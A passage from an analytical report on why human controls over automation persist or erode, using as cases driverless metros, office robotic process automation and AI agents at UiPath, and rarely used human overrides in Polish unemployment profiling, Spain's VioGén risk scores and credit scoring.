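The same lack of choice weakens competition. London's metro doesn't lose passengers if Paris runs more trains at lower cost. Keeping a payments clerk put the wholesaler at a greater disadvantage each time a rival let its clerk go, but a metro's cost of keeping drivers hardly changes when another city automates. Firms do compete to build and run new lines, and RATP Group counts about thirty tenders for automated metros under way or due within three years. But the operator of an existing line can wait for decades without losing business. Weak competition therefore helps explain why old lines keep their drivers, though it wouldn't stop an operator from converting a line if that would save money.

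The 89% of metro length that is not GoA4 is therefore not evidence of lasting buyer caution. In London, the national government, which was paying part of the bill, wanted to remove the drivers, and the operator refused mainly because of the cost. New York's contract keeps a person on the train because a union whose members' jobs were at stake insisted on it.

Caution accounts for some of the cost of conversion. London's would be cheaper if TfL were willing to run unstaffed trains through tunnels with no walkway, or past open platforms with wide gaps. The safety standard stays fixed, and the operator looks for the cheapest way to meet it, which on some old lines is still to staff the train. An executive at the engineering firm WSP recommends GoA3 for existing lines because keeping an attendant aboard can spare the operator the cost of platform doors.

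## Robotic process automation in offices

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that repeats fixed, rule-based steps in the programs a clerk already uses, as the clerk would. An office can therefore automate the clerk's work without changing those programs, whereas a metro operator has to rebuild a line before it can remove the drivers. RPA's scope is about as predictable as a cautious buyer could want. It is less clear that buyers accepted that scope out of caution, because for most of RPA's history vendors had little to sell that could handle work without fixed rules.

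### How a bot works

Suppose a company receives invoices by email and a clerk copies them into an accounting program. A bot (one copy of the RPA software) logs in with its own user name and password and opens the next invoice. It reads the order number and the amount from their usual places on the page, then looks up the order in the purchasing program. If the amounts match, it types the invoice into the accounting program. If they don't, or if it can't find the order number, it puts the invoice in an exception queue for a person and moves on to the next one. It records each step in a log.

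The bot uses only the screens a clerk would see, so the company doesn't have to change the programs underneath. Willcocks, Lacity and Craig (2015) report in *The IT Function and Robotic Process Automation* that office staff with no programming experience can learn to set up a bot within a few weeks. The staff link icons that stand for steps, and the software generates the code.

An attended bot runs on a worker's computer, and the worker starts it and watches the result. An unattended bot runs on a server, on a schedule or whenever work arrives, and people see only the exceptions and the log. Unattended bots save more labour, but their mistakes can spread further before anyone notices.

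Vendors could sell a bot's fixed scope as a safeguard. An auditor can read the bot's rules before it runs and its log afterwards, and the company can limit what the bot's account can access, as it would for an employee. Early adopters told researchers that RPA posed little compliance risk because the software logged every action.

But a bot that does only what its rules specify can still do harm if the rules are incomplete. When the mobile operator Telefónica O2 took advance orders for the iPhone, some excited customers ordered several times. A clerk would probably have guessed that they each wanted one phone, but the bot shipped one for every order. O2 then had to write "common sense" rules that it had never needed to spell out for people. The old code that ruined Knight Capital had also followed its instructions, so the safety of a fixed scope depends on the instructions and the limits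 around them.

### Telefónica O2

O2 had moved much of its back-office work to India, but wages there were rising and the volume of work had more than doubled. In 2010 it tried bots on two simple tasks, moving a customer's number to a new SIM card and adding a credit to an account. The trial lasted two weeks and used test accounts. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) reports that the bots worked so fast that the company's fraud and security team went looking for an intruder. The team traced the activity to Wayne Butterfield, the head of back-office services, who nearly lost his job because he had not told the IT department about the trial.

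The IT department was sceptical of RPA. It thought the bots were "screen scrapers", older tools that replayed a worker's recorded actions exactly and could fail if anyone touched the screen. It also had its own automation software, so O2 had a team use that to automate the SIM swaps. This worked too, but it needed professional developers. O2 projected that RPA would pay for itself in 10 months across ten processes and gain nearly £1 million over three years, while the IT department's software would take up to three years to break even.

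The IT department eventually accepted RPA, and O2 went from 20 bots to 75, then to more than 160. The financial comparison seems to have mattered more than the safety evidence, which at that point was a short trial on test accounts. The gradual expansion was more cautious because it gave O2 time to find faults such as the repeated iPhone orders.

O2 also dropped some human checks around the same time. Staff had been verifying that orders had gone out, and O2 stopped this because the order process was 99.99% accurate. This looks like learning, since the good record came first, but the figures conflict. Butterfield recalled that the staff might find one missing order among hundreds of thousands, while a 0.01% error rate would mean ten in every 100,000. Either the process was better than the quoted figure, or the checkers were missing most of the errors. The check was of little use either way,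 but that would show the orders were safe without it only if the process was better than quoted.

### Xchanging

Xchanging processed premiums and claims for its buyers, the insurers and brokers of the London insurance market. Willcocks, Lacity and Craig (2015), in *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging*, report that its technology staff needed a lot of convincing. The staff worried that bots might leak data or disrupt other systems, and that RPA might alarm insurance customers, who tend to be conservative about new technology.

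Xchanging let its insurance business lead the project but left the servers and technical design to the technology department. A systems manager worked on the project from the first day. Each bot had a duplicate at another site in case of a breakdown, and Xchanging later separated the team that ran the bots from the team that changed them.

One of its bots, which the staff named Poppy, prepared the notices that brokers use to submit premiums. Brokers sent their data in no fixed format, so a person first put it into a standard template. Poppy then checked the data and either created the notice or set the case aside for a person. By May 2015, it was completing 93% of cases at the first attempt.

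Paul Donaldson, who led the project, said that staff still handled about 7% of the automated work. Most of this was exceptions that the rules couldn't deal with, but some was "things process users don't want us to do." He didn't say what those things were or how many there were. His remark is the clearest sign of buyer caution in either case, and it concerns at most a small part of the work.

| | Telefónica O2, April 2015 | Xchanging, mid-2015 |
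|---|---|---|
| Processes automated | 15 | 14 |
| Bots | More than 160 | 27 |
| Cases a month | 400,000 to 500,000 | About 70,000 |
| Reported savings | 650% to 800% return over three years | 11% to 30% of the cost of each process |

The reported savings are weak evidence because the companies themselves supplied the figures, the studies covered successful projects, and Blue Prism, which sold both companies their RPA software, sponsored the research. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), the journal version of the O2 case, puts the return at up to 200% a year, somewhat less than 650% over three years implies. The Xchanging figures are also imprecise. In one passage the bot finishes 500 notices in about 30 minutes, but in another it takes five minutes to process 25. At that rate, 500 would take an hour and 40 minutes unless several bots shared the work.

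The studies are more useful on the objections that RPA met. A sponsor that wants to sell software has little reason to invent resistance from IT departments, though it has good reason to show that the resistance was overcome. At O2 and at a large utility, RPA began outside the IT department and stayed small until IT was involved and satisfied. The IT department had something close to a veto within the firm, and it relented in return for more control over the bots. Willcocks and colleagues recommend a governance board, with members from IT and the business units, to choose which processes to automate and manage the risks.

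### What happened as use grew

O2 and Xchanging used unattended bots from the beginning and kept people for the exceptions, though a firm might be expected to start with attended bots and stop watching them once it trusted them. O2's live bots ran on virtual machines under a central controller, and Xchanging's Poppy worked to a schedule. It is unclear how many other firms moved from attended to unattended bots, or on what evidence.

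There is a little more evidence about breakdowns. Butterfield said that the Blue Prism software had failed only a handful of times in five years, but O2's own servers couldn't cope when the number of bots quadrupled. At Leeds Building Society, a British mortgage lender, bots completed 98% of the work on first assessments of mortgage applications but only 70% of the work on maturing savings accounts. In its electronic identity searches, 9% of cases were exceptions under the business rules and another 4% were system failures.

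Software that works through screens can fail when a screen changes. If an update moves the box for the invoice amount, a bot may stop or read the wrong number. The figures from O2, Xchanging and Leeds do not separate these failures from other faults. They were still enough of a problem in 2026 for the RPA vendor UiPath to advertise a remedy in its annual filing with the American securities regulator. The *Form 10-K* (2026) describes automation that adapts to changed screens without being reconfigured.

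Adoption was slower than the reported returns would suggest. In Outsourcing Journal's *The IT Function and RPA*, Willcocks called it surprisingly slow, although it was accelerating in 2016 from a low base. Neil Wright of Blue Prism said programmes failed to spread when middle managers ran them within one division and senior executives did not push them. A decade later, UiPath still told investors that much of its target market relied on manual work for most of its operations. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but vendors also have reason not to exaggerate how little their market has automated.

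UiPath's recent customer figures suggest uneven use. It had about 10,750 customers in both January 2025 and January 2026, and about 10,250 by October 2026. MarketBeat's *UiPath Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that most of the customers who left were among the smallest, while the number paying at least $1 million a year rose by 18% over twelve months. Some of the small customers may have left because their programmes stalled, while others may have switched to a competitor or gone out of business.

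### Language models in the same products

RPA vendors had used AI to read documents for years, but language models let them offer software that could decide what to do next. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, UiPath (2025) presented itself as a company for "agentic automation", in which AI agents, bots and people share the work. Its agent products went on general sale in spring 2025. In its results for the quarter to April 2026, UiPath (2026) claimed that customers were moving these products from pilots into production.

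UiPath's annual filing shows how the company expects customers to divide a process. Bots do rule-based tasks in other programs, models extract information from documents that vary in layout, and agents do work that needs judgment, with people brought in where necessary. The ready-made products UiPath released in February 2026 summarise medical records, check the quality of loans, and generate and approve price quotes. The company also sells controls for the agents, including access limits, a log, and a filter that hides personal details before text reaches a language model.

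The invoice example shows why a buyer might divide the work this way. Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 monthly invoices go to the clerk because their layouts are unfamiliar. If a model reads those instead and gets the amount wrong on 2%, it makes 20 errors. If the bot still compares each amount with the order, it might catch 18 of them and send those invoices to the clerk, leaving two wrong entries. If the model also decides what to pay, all 20 errors could turn into payments.

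In this arrangement, the model takes over some of the clerk's work and the fixed rules stay in place. That is good for the company if the rules catch most errors. But a person also used to review unusual cases in the exception queue, and some of those, such as a forged invoice for a real order, would pass a rule that only compares amounts.

UiPath's chief executive, Daniel Dines, similarly argues for keeping fixed rules. In the results for the quarter to July 2026, UiPath (2026) quoted him saying that AI increases the need for the "exactness" of rule-based automation. He repeated the point three months later, when UiPath (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of $1.998 billion, up 12%. His company sells both kinds of product and built its business on the rule-based kind, so he would probably say this whether or not buyers agreed.

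Sales are better evidence of what buyers want than his statements, though still indirect. According to Parameter (2026), AI products accounted for $200 million of UiPath's $1.853 billion in recurring revenue in January 2026, or about 11%. That includes document processing, so agents alone made up a smaller share. The other $1.653 billion nearly equalled the company's total recurring revenue a year earlier, $1.666 billion, some of which probably also came from document processing. Customers therefore seem to have added AI to their fixed-rule bots without replacing many of them, although exchange rates inflated the year's growth.

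By the quarter to October 2026, AI was part of 17 of UiPath's 20 largest deals. A deal can include AI without letting it decide anything important, so this figure doesn't show which steps the customers handed over. A survey of how customers divide their processes would be more informative than anything in the accounts. Most teams in the survey by Pan and colleagues limited their agents to ten steps, which suggests that many buyers still restrict their agents closely.

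MarketBeat also reports that UiPath's largest projects were taking longer to approve, with bigger pilots and more people to convince. Approval can take up to 12 months, compared with three to six for an ordinary automation project. Some of this may be caution about agents, but these projects can replace whole systems, which a company would want to consider for longer even without AI.

### Did profit overcome caution?

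The record on RPA doesn't show that cost pressure led companies to give up their controls. It drove O2 to automate, and Butterfield went around his IT department to do it sooner, but the department's involvement grew as the bots spread. The controls the department wanted were also cheap, since a log costs almost nothing to keep and a fixed rule doesn't slow a bot down. C, as defined in the first section, stayed small, so a company had little to gain by giving these controls up.

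People stayed in the process mainly because of what the software could not do. In 2010 O2 invited vendors to bid, and only Blue Prism offered RPA. Xchanging's staff arranged brokers' data by hand because the bot needed it in a standard template. O2, by contrast, left small jobs to people because automating a process wasn't worthwhile unless it saved the work of at least three employees. We can't tell from these practices whether either company would have refused a more capable system.

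Agents give buyers that choice, and they also make human control more expensive, because a model might now handle each case reserved for a person for less money. UiPath says executives are pressing the managers who buy its agents to move faster while also strengthening governance. It also claims that organisations have adopted AI faster than they can govern it. UiPath sells governance tools, so it benefits if customers believe this. If the claim is right, some buyers have already loosened control before they had evidence that doing so was safe.

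Offices can collect such evidence much faster than airlines can. If a model handles 3,000 cases without an error, a buyer can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below one in 1,000. Xchanging's bots processed that many cases in less than two days. But someone has to check all 3,000 cases. If each check takes five minutes, about as long as a person at Xchanging took to prepare one notice, that is 250 hours of work. The buyer would also have to check again whenever the vendor changed the model or a new kind of case arrived.

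## Human override authority that is rarely used

In some organisations, the people who check an automated system's decisions have the power to overrule them but hardly ever do. This can mean that reviewers approve whatever they see, or that they seldom have reason to object.

Two of the best-known examples come from public agencies in Poland and Spain. Neither agency had a competitor that could gain by dropping the human check, but both were short of staff time, and most of the harm from a wrong decision fell on the people whose cases they decided.

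### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish labour offices used a computer program to measure how employable people were and decide what help to offer them (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, 2020). A clerk interviewed each person and picked from fixed answers, including 22 for the main obstacle to returning to work. The program then assigned the person one of three profiles. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. People in profile III, whom the program rated furthest from a job, could get very little of the usual help.

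Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, or about six in every 1,000. Since 330 of every 1,000 people were put in profile III, 98% of them would have stayed there even if every change had moved someone out of it.

Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, studied the system using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. Explanations for the low rate of overrides include clerks' lack of time, fear of their supervisors and belief that the computer was objective. HIIG notes that the rules also made it difficult to change a profile. Unemployed people couldn't make clerks reconsider, because profiling deprived them of a right of appeal, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

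The 0.58% may understate how much the clerks influenced the results. A clerk who wanted a different profile could choose a different answer from the 22, and the program would then compute that profile without an override appearing in the statistics.

Poland's government abolished the profiling in 2019 because the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled the year before that the rules for profiling belonged in an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation.

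### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman is to suffer further violence from a partner or former partner she has reported. Officers fill in a form, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a risk level. The level determines her protection, which ranges from follow-up calls to 24-hour surveillance.

Spanish police accept the risk level computed by VioGén about 95% of the time, officials said in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by the Malaysian paper The Star. The figure may be much older than the article. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also dates it to 2014. The ministry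 has since revised the form. Eticas also restates the figure as the share of officers who leave the score unchanged, which is a different claim because a few officers could be making most of the changes.

The rules keep the rate low. Officers can raise the risk level but not lower it, according to a research summary by Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues. An officer who thinks the level is too high therefore counts as having accepted it. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current protocol, allows an increase only on the basis of signs that the form doesn't capture. It leaves the final decision to the officer, but an officer who has already entered everything relevant into the form has no grounds for raising the result.

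The investigation in The Star found risk levels for 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had put 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Most women are at those levels, including 83% of the active cases in 2024, so the 55 cases alone don't show that officers should have overruled it far more often. Martínez Garay and colleagues report that killings followed in 0.01% of negligible-risk cases from 2013 to 2015, compared with 0.32% of high-risk ones, so the formula did separate the cases. To find the one woman in 10,000 at the negligible level whose partner will kill her, an officer needs to know something about her that the form leaves out.

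In January 2022 Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid after her husband beat her with part of a shoe rack. VioGén gave her a low risk level, the police accepted it, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Her neighbours told reporters that the police had never interviewed them. The police had the power to raise her risk level, but it was of little use without the information the neighbours might have given.

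A judge can act as a second check, but may rely on the same risk rating. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing VioGén's rating of negligible risk and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

Repeat attacks are much more common than killings, so reviewers have more cases to study. About 14% of the women whom VioGén rated low risk reported further harm. An analyst could take women with the same computed risk level and check whether those whose level an officer raised were attacked more often. This comparison would be hard to interpret, because a raised level brings more protection, and if that protection works, a correct override looks unnecessary.

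One of VioGén's designers, Juan José López-Ossorio, told ABC News that officers who have used the tool for a long time tend to trust it. They may have learned to trust it by seeing its predictions come true. But they hear about a wrong prediction only if the woman comes back to the police, so some of the trust could be habit.

The 2025 protocol removed the "negligible" risk level, partly because some women rated at that level had suffered serious attacks. The Interior Ministry changed the ratings the system gives officers rather than relying on officers to overrule it more often.

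### Loan officers who overrule a credit score

A loan officer makes a positive override by accepting an applicant whose score calls for rejection, and a negative override by rejecting one whose score calls for acceptance. Rona-Tas cites three early studies, by Main in 1977, Chandler and Coffman in 1979, and Nelson in 1983, in which positive overrides tended to be mistakes.

Rona-Tas doesn't find this convincing. The studies ignored negative overrides, and they compared the applicants whom officers had let in with the average borrower. He thinks the right comparison is with borrowers whose scores just cleared the cut-off. The bank also chooses the cut-off, so a score just below it doesn't mean the model has classified the applicant as bad.

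The hypothetical scorecard from the section on credit scoring shows how much the choice of comparison matters. About 9 loans in 100 go bad at its cut-off of 80 points, and about 17 in 100 at 60 points. Suppose that officers accept 100 applicants with 60 points, and 10 of them default. These borrowers did almost as well as those at the cut-off and much better than the score predicted, so the officers must have known something that the score left out. But if only 3 in 100 of all the lender's borrowers default, comparing the officers' choices with that average would make them look terrible.

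They still lost money for the lender. At the earlier figures of $100 earned on each good loan and $1,000 lost on each bad one, the 90 good loans earn $9,000 and the 10 bad ones lose $10,000. An override can therefore be based on real information and still lose money.

Negative overrides are even harder to judge, because an applicant the officer rejects never gets the chance to repay. A lender could learn more by randomly choosing which staff may override the model. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) describes such an experiment, in which only some lenders could adjust a machine-generated credit assessment. Discretion improved the results, apparently because the lenders had information the model lacked.

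The underwriters in the car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues decided in the algorithm's place. Costello and colleagues instead let people start from the machine's answer and correct it, which makes better use of whatever they know. This difference may explain why the two findings seem to contradict each other.

### What an override rate can and can't tell

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 300 of them wrong, and reviewers overrule 100. If half of the overrides are right, the reviewers correct 50 errors and miss 250. The other 50 overrides turn correct decisions into wrong ones, so the total is still 300, and the agency has paid for a review that did not reduce errors.

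Now suppose only 20 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong. If reviewers overrule 100, at least 80 of those overrides must be mistakes, leaving at least 80 errors instead of the 20 there would have been without review. The 1% override rate that was too low in the first case, at least for reviewers who can spot the errors, is too high in this one.

This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If letting a wrong decision stand does harm H, and wrongly overturning a correct one does harm h, an override is worthwhile when

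$$qH > (1-q)h, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{h}{H+h}$$

where q is the chance that the system is wrong in that case. If leaving a woman in danger is 50 times as bad as protecting one who turns out not to need it, an officer should raise the level whenever the chance that it is too low exceeds about 2%. By that standard, 100 overrides that catch all 20 errors are well worth the 80 unnecessary ones. The rule that lets Spanish police raise a level but not lower it makes sense for the same reason.

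So the override rate alone can't show whether reviewers are any good. That depends on whether they overrule wrong outputs more often than right ones, and measuring this requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault caused the system to miscalculate some of its inputs and show staff wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared those scores with the correct ones. Staff had changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

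The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they had the details of the call and the family's records, so they could notice an odd score. This is good evidence that people can catch errors in ordinary work, although a badly wrong input may be easier to notice than a formula that is slightly wrong about everyone.

Judges depart from risk scores much more readily than Polish clerks departed from profiles, with mixed results. In Virginia, scores were meant to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the scores but often departed from them, notably by treating young defendants leniently despite their high scores. Neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell detectably. The judges may have had a good reason for this leniency, since many people think youth makes an offender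 less blameworthy, and a score that predicts reoffending doesn't account for blame.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. Banning overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse.

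### Why reviewers go along with the system

Heavy caseloads are part of the reason in Spain. A commander in Seville told the New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive every day, and a police union said that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the score less as their workload grows. If a proper review took an hour, reviewing 20 new cases a day would occupy two or three officers full-time.

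Blame can also make agreeing with the system the safer choice. Suppose a clerk in a labour office thinks a profile is 70% likely to be wrong. A supervisor will ask why if the clerk changes it and turns out to be mistaken, but nobody will ask if the clerk leaves it alone. A clerk who mainly wants to avoid trouble will therefore leave it alone, even though it is probably wrong. Rona-Tas describes similar protection for lenders, who can say after a loan goes bad that they followed standard procedure.

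It is less clear who gets the blame in Spain. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén, told the New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police" of responsibility. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher on AI and human decisions, said that the system gets the credit for successes while people get the blame for failures. Both could be right if officers feel protected from blame when they accept a score and learn only after a killing that they weren't. González Escarraman's family won a judgment against the state in 2020, but the judgment doesn't show what happened to any individual officer.

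Other reviewers see only the answers on a form, which the formula also uses. They can at most weigh those facts differently, and a formula usually weighs them more consistently. Agreeing nearly every time may be the sensible policy for these reviewers, and the organisation gets little from paying for the review.

Another cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. It affects even people who have the time and knowledge to disagree. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors written cases to diagnose, along with advice from a language model. The researchers planted errors in some of the advice given to half the doctors. Those doctors were about 73% accurate, compared with 85% for the others, even though all of them had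 taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The trial had no group without advice, so it doesn't show whether using the model was worse than working alone. Pilots who rely on the autopilot have a related problem, which is that they lose practice at flying manually.

### The objection to requiring human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do the oversight they are assigned. He also argues that the requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can adopt an algorithm that nobody would trust on its own, point to the official who has the final say, and leave that official to take the blame when the algorithm fails.

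In VioGén, officers' rarely used power to change the computed level helped keep outsiders from checking the formula. According to Eticas, a Spanish law requires public bodies to arrange supervision and auditing of their automated decisions, but only those in which no person takes part. An officer formally decides each VioGén case, so the law doesn't apply, even if the computed level stands 95% of the time. Eticas offered to audit the system from the inside for free, but the ministry never accepted.

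Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, supports his doubts about individual reviewers. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. An auditor with all the records can notice a pattern that appears only across hundreds of applicants, which a reviewer who sees one at a time can hardly do.

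The screeners in Allegheny County are the best counterexample to the claim that people can't do the job. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) reply differently in *Humans in the Loop*, pointing out that a person may be there for reasons other than catching errors, such as explaining a decision or treating the applicant with dignity. They conclude that lawmakers should say which job they have in mind and equip the person to do it. This is compatible with most of what Green says, because a clerk who listens to an unemployed man and explains his profile helps him, but the profile may still be wrong.

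### What makes review more effective

Agudo told the New York Times that people should state their own decision before they see the machine's. In an experiment she and colleagues published in 2024 as *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, wrong advice reduced people's accuracy more when they saw it before forming a judgment. Deciding first takes longer, so the agency loses much of the time it bought the system to save.

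The effort needed to override a system also affects how often people do it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it. An agency that makes officers justify every override in writing, but lets them accept a score with one click, is probably discouraging good overrides along with bad ones.

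Reviewers may also do better with fewer cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked people online to check whether statements were true. When the AI system was confident, people put in less effort, but they still gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. The best policy in the experiment was to automate the cases where the system was confident and send people only the uncertain ones. This policy depends on the system being right when it is confident, and it would not have helped Hemid unless VioGén had been uncertain about her case.

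An agency can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airport scanners do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. If labour-office clerks caught 20 out of 50 planted errors, the office would know that they missed about 60% of errors like those, whatever their override rate. The planted cases would take some of the clerks' time and would test only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

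## What separates the cases where caution lasted

Some human controls have survived pressure to drop them, but not always because of caution. European airliners keep two pilots in the cockpit because a regulator requires it, whereas most metro trains keep a driver largely because old lines are expensive to convert. The table compares nine cases. For index arbitrage and portfolio insurance, the control was customers' own refusal of the trade or the product, so dropping the control means going back to it.

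| Case | Who was cautious | Who held a veto | Who bore the loss | What dropping the control earned | What switching cost | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index arbitrage | Fund managers, retail brokers | The exchange and the SEC | Investors, if it worsened falls | Under 1% of revenue at two firms | Almost nothing | Several firms resumed; some retail firms stayed out |
| Portfolio insurance | Pension funds, after the 1987 crash | Nobody | The funds and other investors | A chance to hold more stocks | Very little | Out of favour after 1987, with some recovery by 1990 |
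| Trading automation at large | Some investors and traders | Securities and futures regulators | The firm itself or other investors | Speed, lower labour costs | New systems | Widespread, within technical limits |
| Credit scoring | Credit managers, bankers | Nobody; the 1974 law favoured scores | Lenders, unless they sold the loans | About $1,000 a loan at one car dealer | About $32,000 for an early scorecard | Standard for small loans |
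| Third crew member | Pilots' unions | The FAA; unions, by contract | Crews, passengers, airlines | Several salaries per aircraft | New aircraft types | Two-person crews endorsed in 1981 |
| Second pilot in cruise | EASA, pilots' unions | EASA | Crews, passengers, airlines | Probably nothing under current duty limits | New cockpit systems, training | Decision postponed to 2030 |
| Manual flying practice | Accident investigators | Regulators | Crews, passengers, airlines | Fuel, training time | Nothing, as autopilots are standard | Compulsory in simulators, voluntary on ordinary flights |
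| Driverless metros | Unions, some operators | Unions, by contract in New York | Passengers, operators | Drivers' wages, more capacity | Little on worn-out lines; over £7 billion across London | 11% of metro length by the end of 2023 |
| RPA | IT departments | IT departments, within the firm | The company and its customers | Little, as logs and fixed rules are cheap | Little | Fixed rules kept, AI agents added |

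### Five explanations

The size of the forgone profit does not fully explain where caution lasted. It fits RPA, where companies had little to gain by giving up logs and fixed rules and caution held. It fits index arbitrage worst, because Morgan Stanley went back to trading for its own account within nine months, even though it put that trading at about 0.5% of revenue.

Revenue may understate what was at stake. In August 1989 an analyst at Sanford C. Bernstein called the trade "a very meaningful profit source," according to the Los Angeles Times. Profit also helps explain who stopped early. Shearson was one of the largest program traders but earned very little of its profit that way, the paper reported. But resuming cost almost nothing, so even a modest profit was enough to bring firms back.

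Rivalry between operators explains more. It put pressure on brokerages that gave up index arbitrage and on banks without credit scores, but not on pension funds without portfolio insurance. However, rivalry only threatens a control that some competitor is free to drop. Airlines compete fiercely, yet every European airline still has two pilots at the controls. Operators can also drop a control without rivalry, as the Paris metro did when it removed drivers.

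Buyers who bore the losses from failures did not always stay cautious longer. Pension funds did, but lenders bore the losses on most of their loans and gave up judgmental lending anyway. Their losses gave them a reason to find out which method worked, and the results mostly favoured scores. Bearing the loss seems to make a buyer pay attention to evidence, which may favour automation over human control. Who bore the loss can't explain why the two cockpit cases differ, because pilots were risking their own lives in both.

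The easiest explanation for why airliners still have two pilots is that someone outside the market can veto removing one. A federal rule and union contracts once protected the third crew member too, but those who hold a veto can change their minds, as the FAA did. They can also leave their powers unused, as regulators have done by encouraging pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights without requiring them to.

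Delay helps whichever practice is already in place. Rasmussen wrote that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop a detailed safety rule. EASA already requires two pilots, so postponing a decision keeps that rule in force. Index arbitrage was already under way when customers objected, so traders could continue while the exchange worked out limits on it.

The cost of changing installed equipment explains well why caution lasted on the old metro lines. It explains portfolio insurance least well, because a fund could buy the service again without replacing any equipment. Yet revenue at Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, the firm that invented portfolio insurance, fell by half immediately after the crash, according to Fortune (1990). A revised version was winning customers by 1990, especially outside the United States, but the low cost of switching hadn't prevented the original's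 decline. RPA was also cheap to install, but it spread slowly.

The quality of the evidence about the automated system separates the cases about as well as any of the five explanations, none of which covers it. Caution lasted with portfolio insurance, which disappointed its buyers in the week they needed it most, and with single-pilot flying, which nobody has shown to be as safe as flying with two. It gave way with two-person crews, which had a long safety record by 1981. Index arbitrage is again the exception, because brokerages stopped and resumed it while regulators still disagreed about whether it did harm.

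### Learning, erosion and technical limits

Learning explains the removal of the third crew member better than erosion does, because the safety record came before the official endorsement. Learning also explains the conversion of Line 1 in Paris, because the operator already had a driverless line. Credit scoring is a mixed case, because many lenders adopted it to save time and money and learned only afterwards how their own loans performed.

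Index arbitrage is the clearest case of caution eroding. In October 1989 the president of Bear Stearns said the firm would wait to see what regulators or Congress did to steady the market before deciding whether to resume the practice, the Los Angeles Times reported. By mid-December the firm had decided to resume, without waiting for those safeguards. The exchange did not impose its new trading restrictions until the following July. The bill to strengthen the SEC's power to prohibit program trading in volatile periods, which WatersTechnology's *CORE DUMP* reported had cleared the House, also came later.

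Experience can also make buyers more cautious, as it did with portfolio insurance, though they may have overreacted. In *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, Rubinstein (1988) wrote that most programmes had met their guaranteed minimum returns, although many had done worse than expected. Programmes that had already hedged about half their exposure probably did better than more aggressive ones. Rubinstein co-founded the firm that invented the product, so he had reason to defend it. If he was right, a fund might sensibly have kept a more conservative version. The revival by 1990 could therefore reflect learning, but it could also mean that memories of the crash had faded.

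Technical limits replaced a person most clearly on Line 1, where platform doors and sensors took over the driver's job of watching the platform. Similarly, newer cockpits automatically monitor systems that a flight engineer used to manage. In offices, a bot's rules check routine cases that a clerk once checked, though people still handle exceptions. Limits on automated trading replaced brokers' promises and customers' boycotts, but mostly not people who had been approving orders.

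A single decision can remove a limit that binds every firm in a market. The New York Stock Exchange abolished its restrictions on index arbitrage in October 2007, though they had taken effect 15 times in the first ten months of that year. It did not seek or receive written comments, and the SEC waived the usual 30-day wait. No union jobs depended on the rule, whereas a metro operator that wants to remove its drivers may have to negotiate with their union for years.

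### Rasmussen on drift towards the limit

Rasmussen pictured an organisation as moving within a space that has three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its workers have more to do than they will accept if it crosses the second, and its work is no longer safe if it crosses the third. Managers looking for savings and workers looking for easier methods both push it towards the third. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only for as long as somebody keeps it going.

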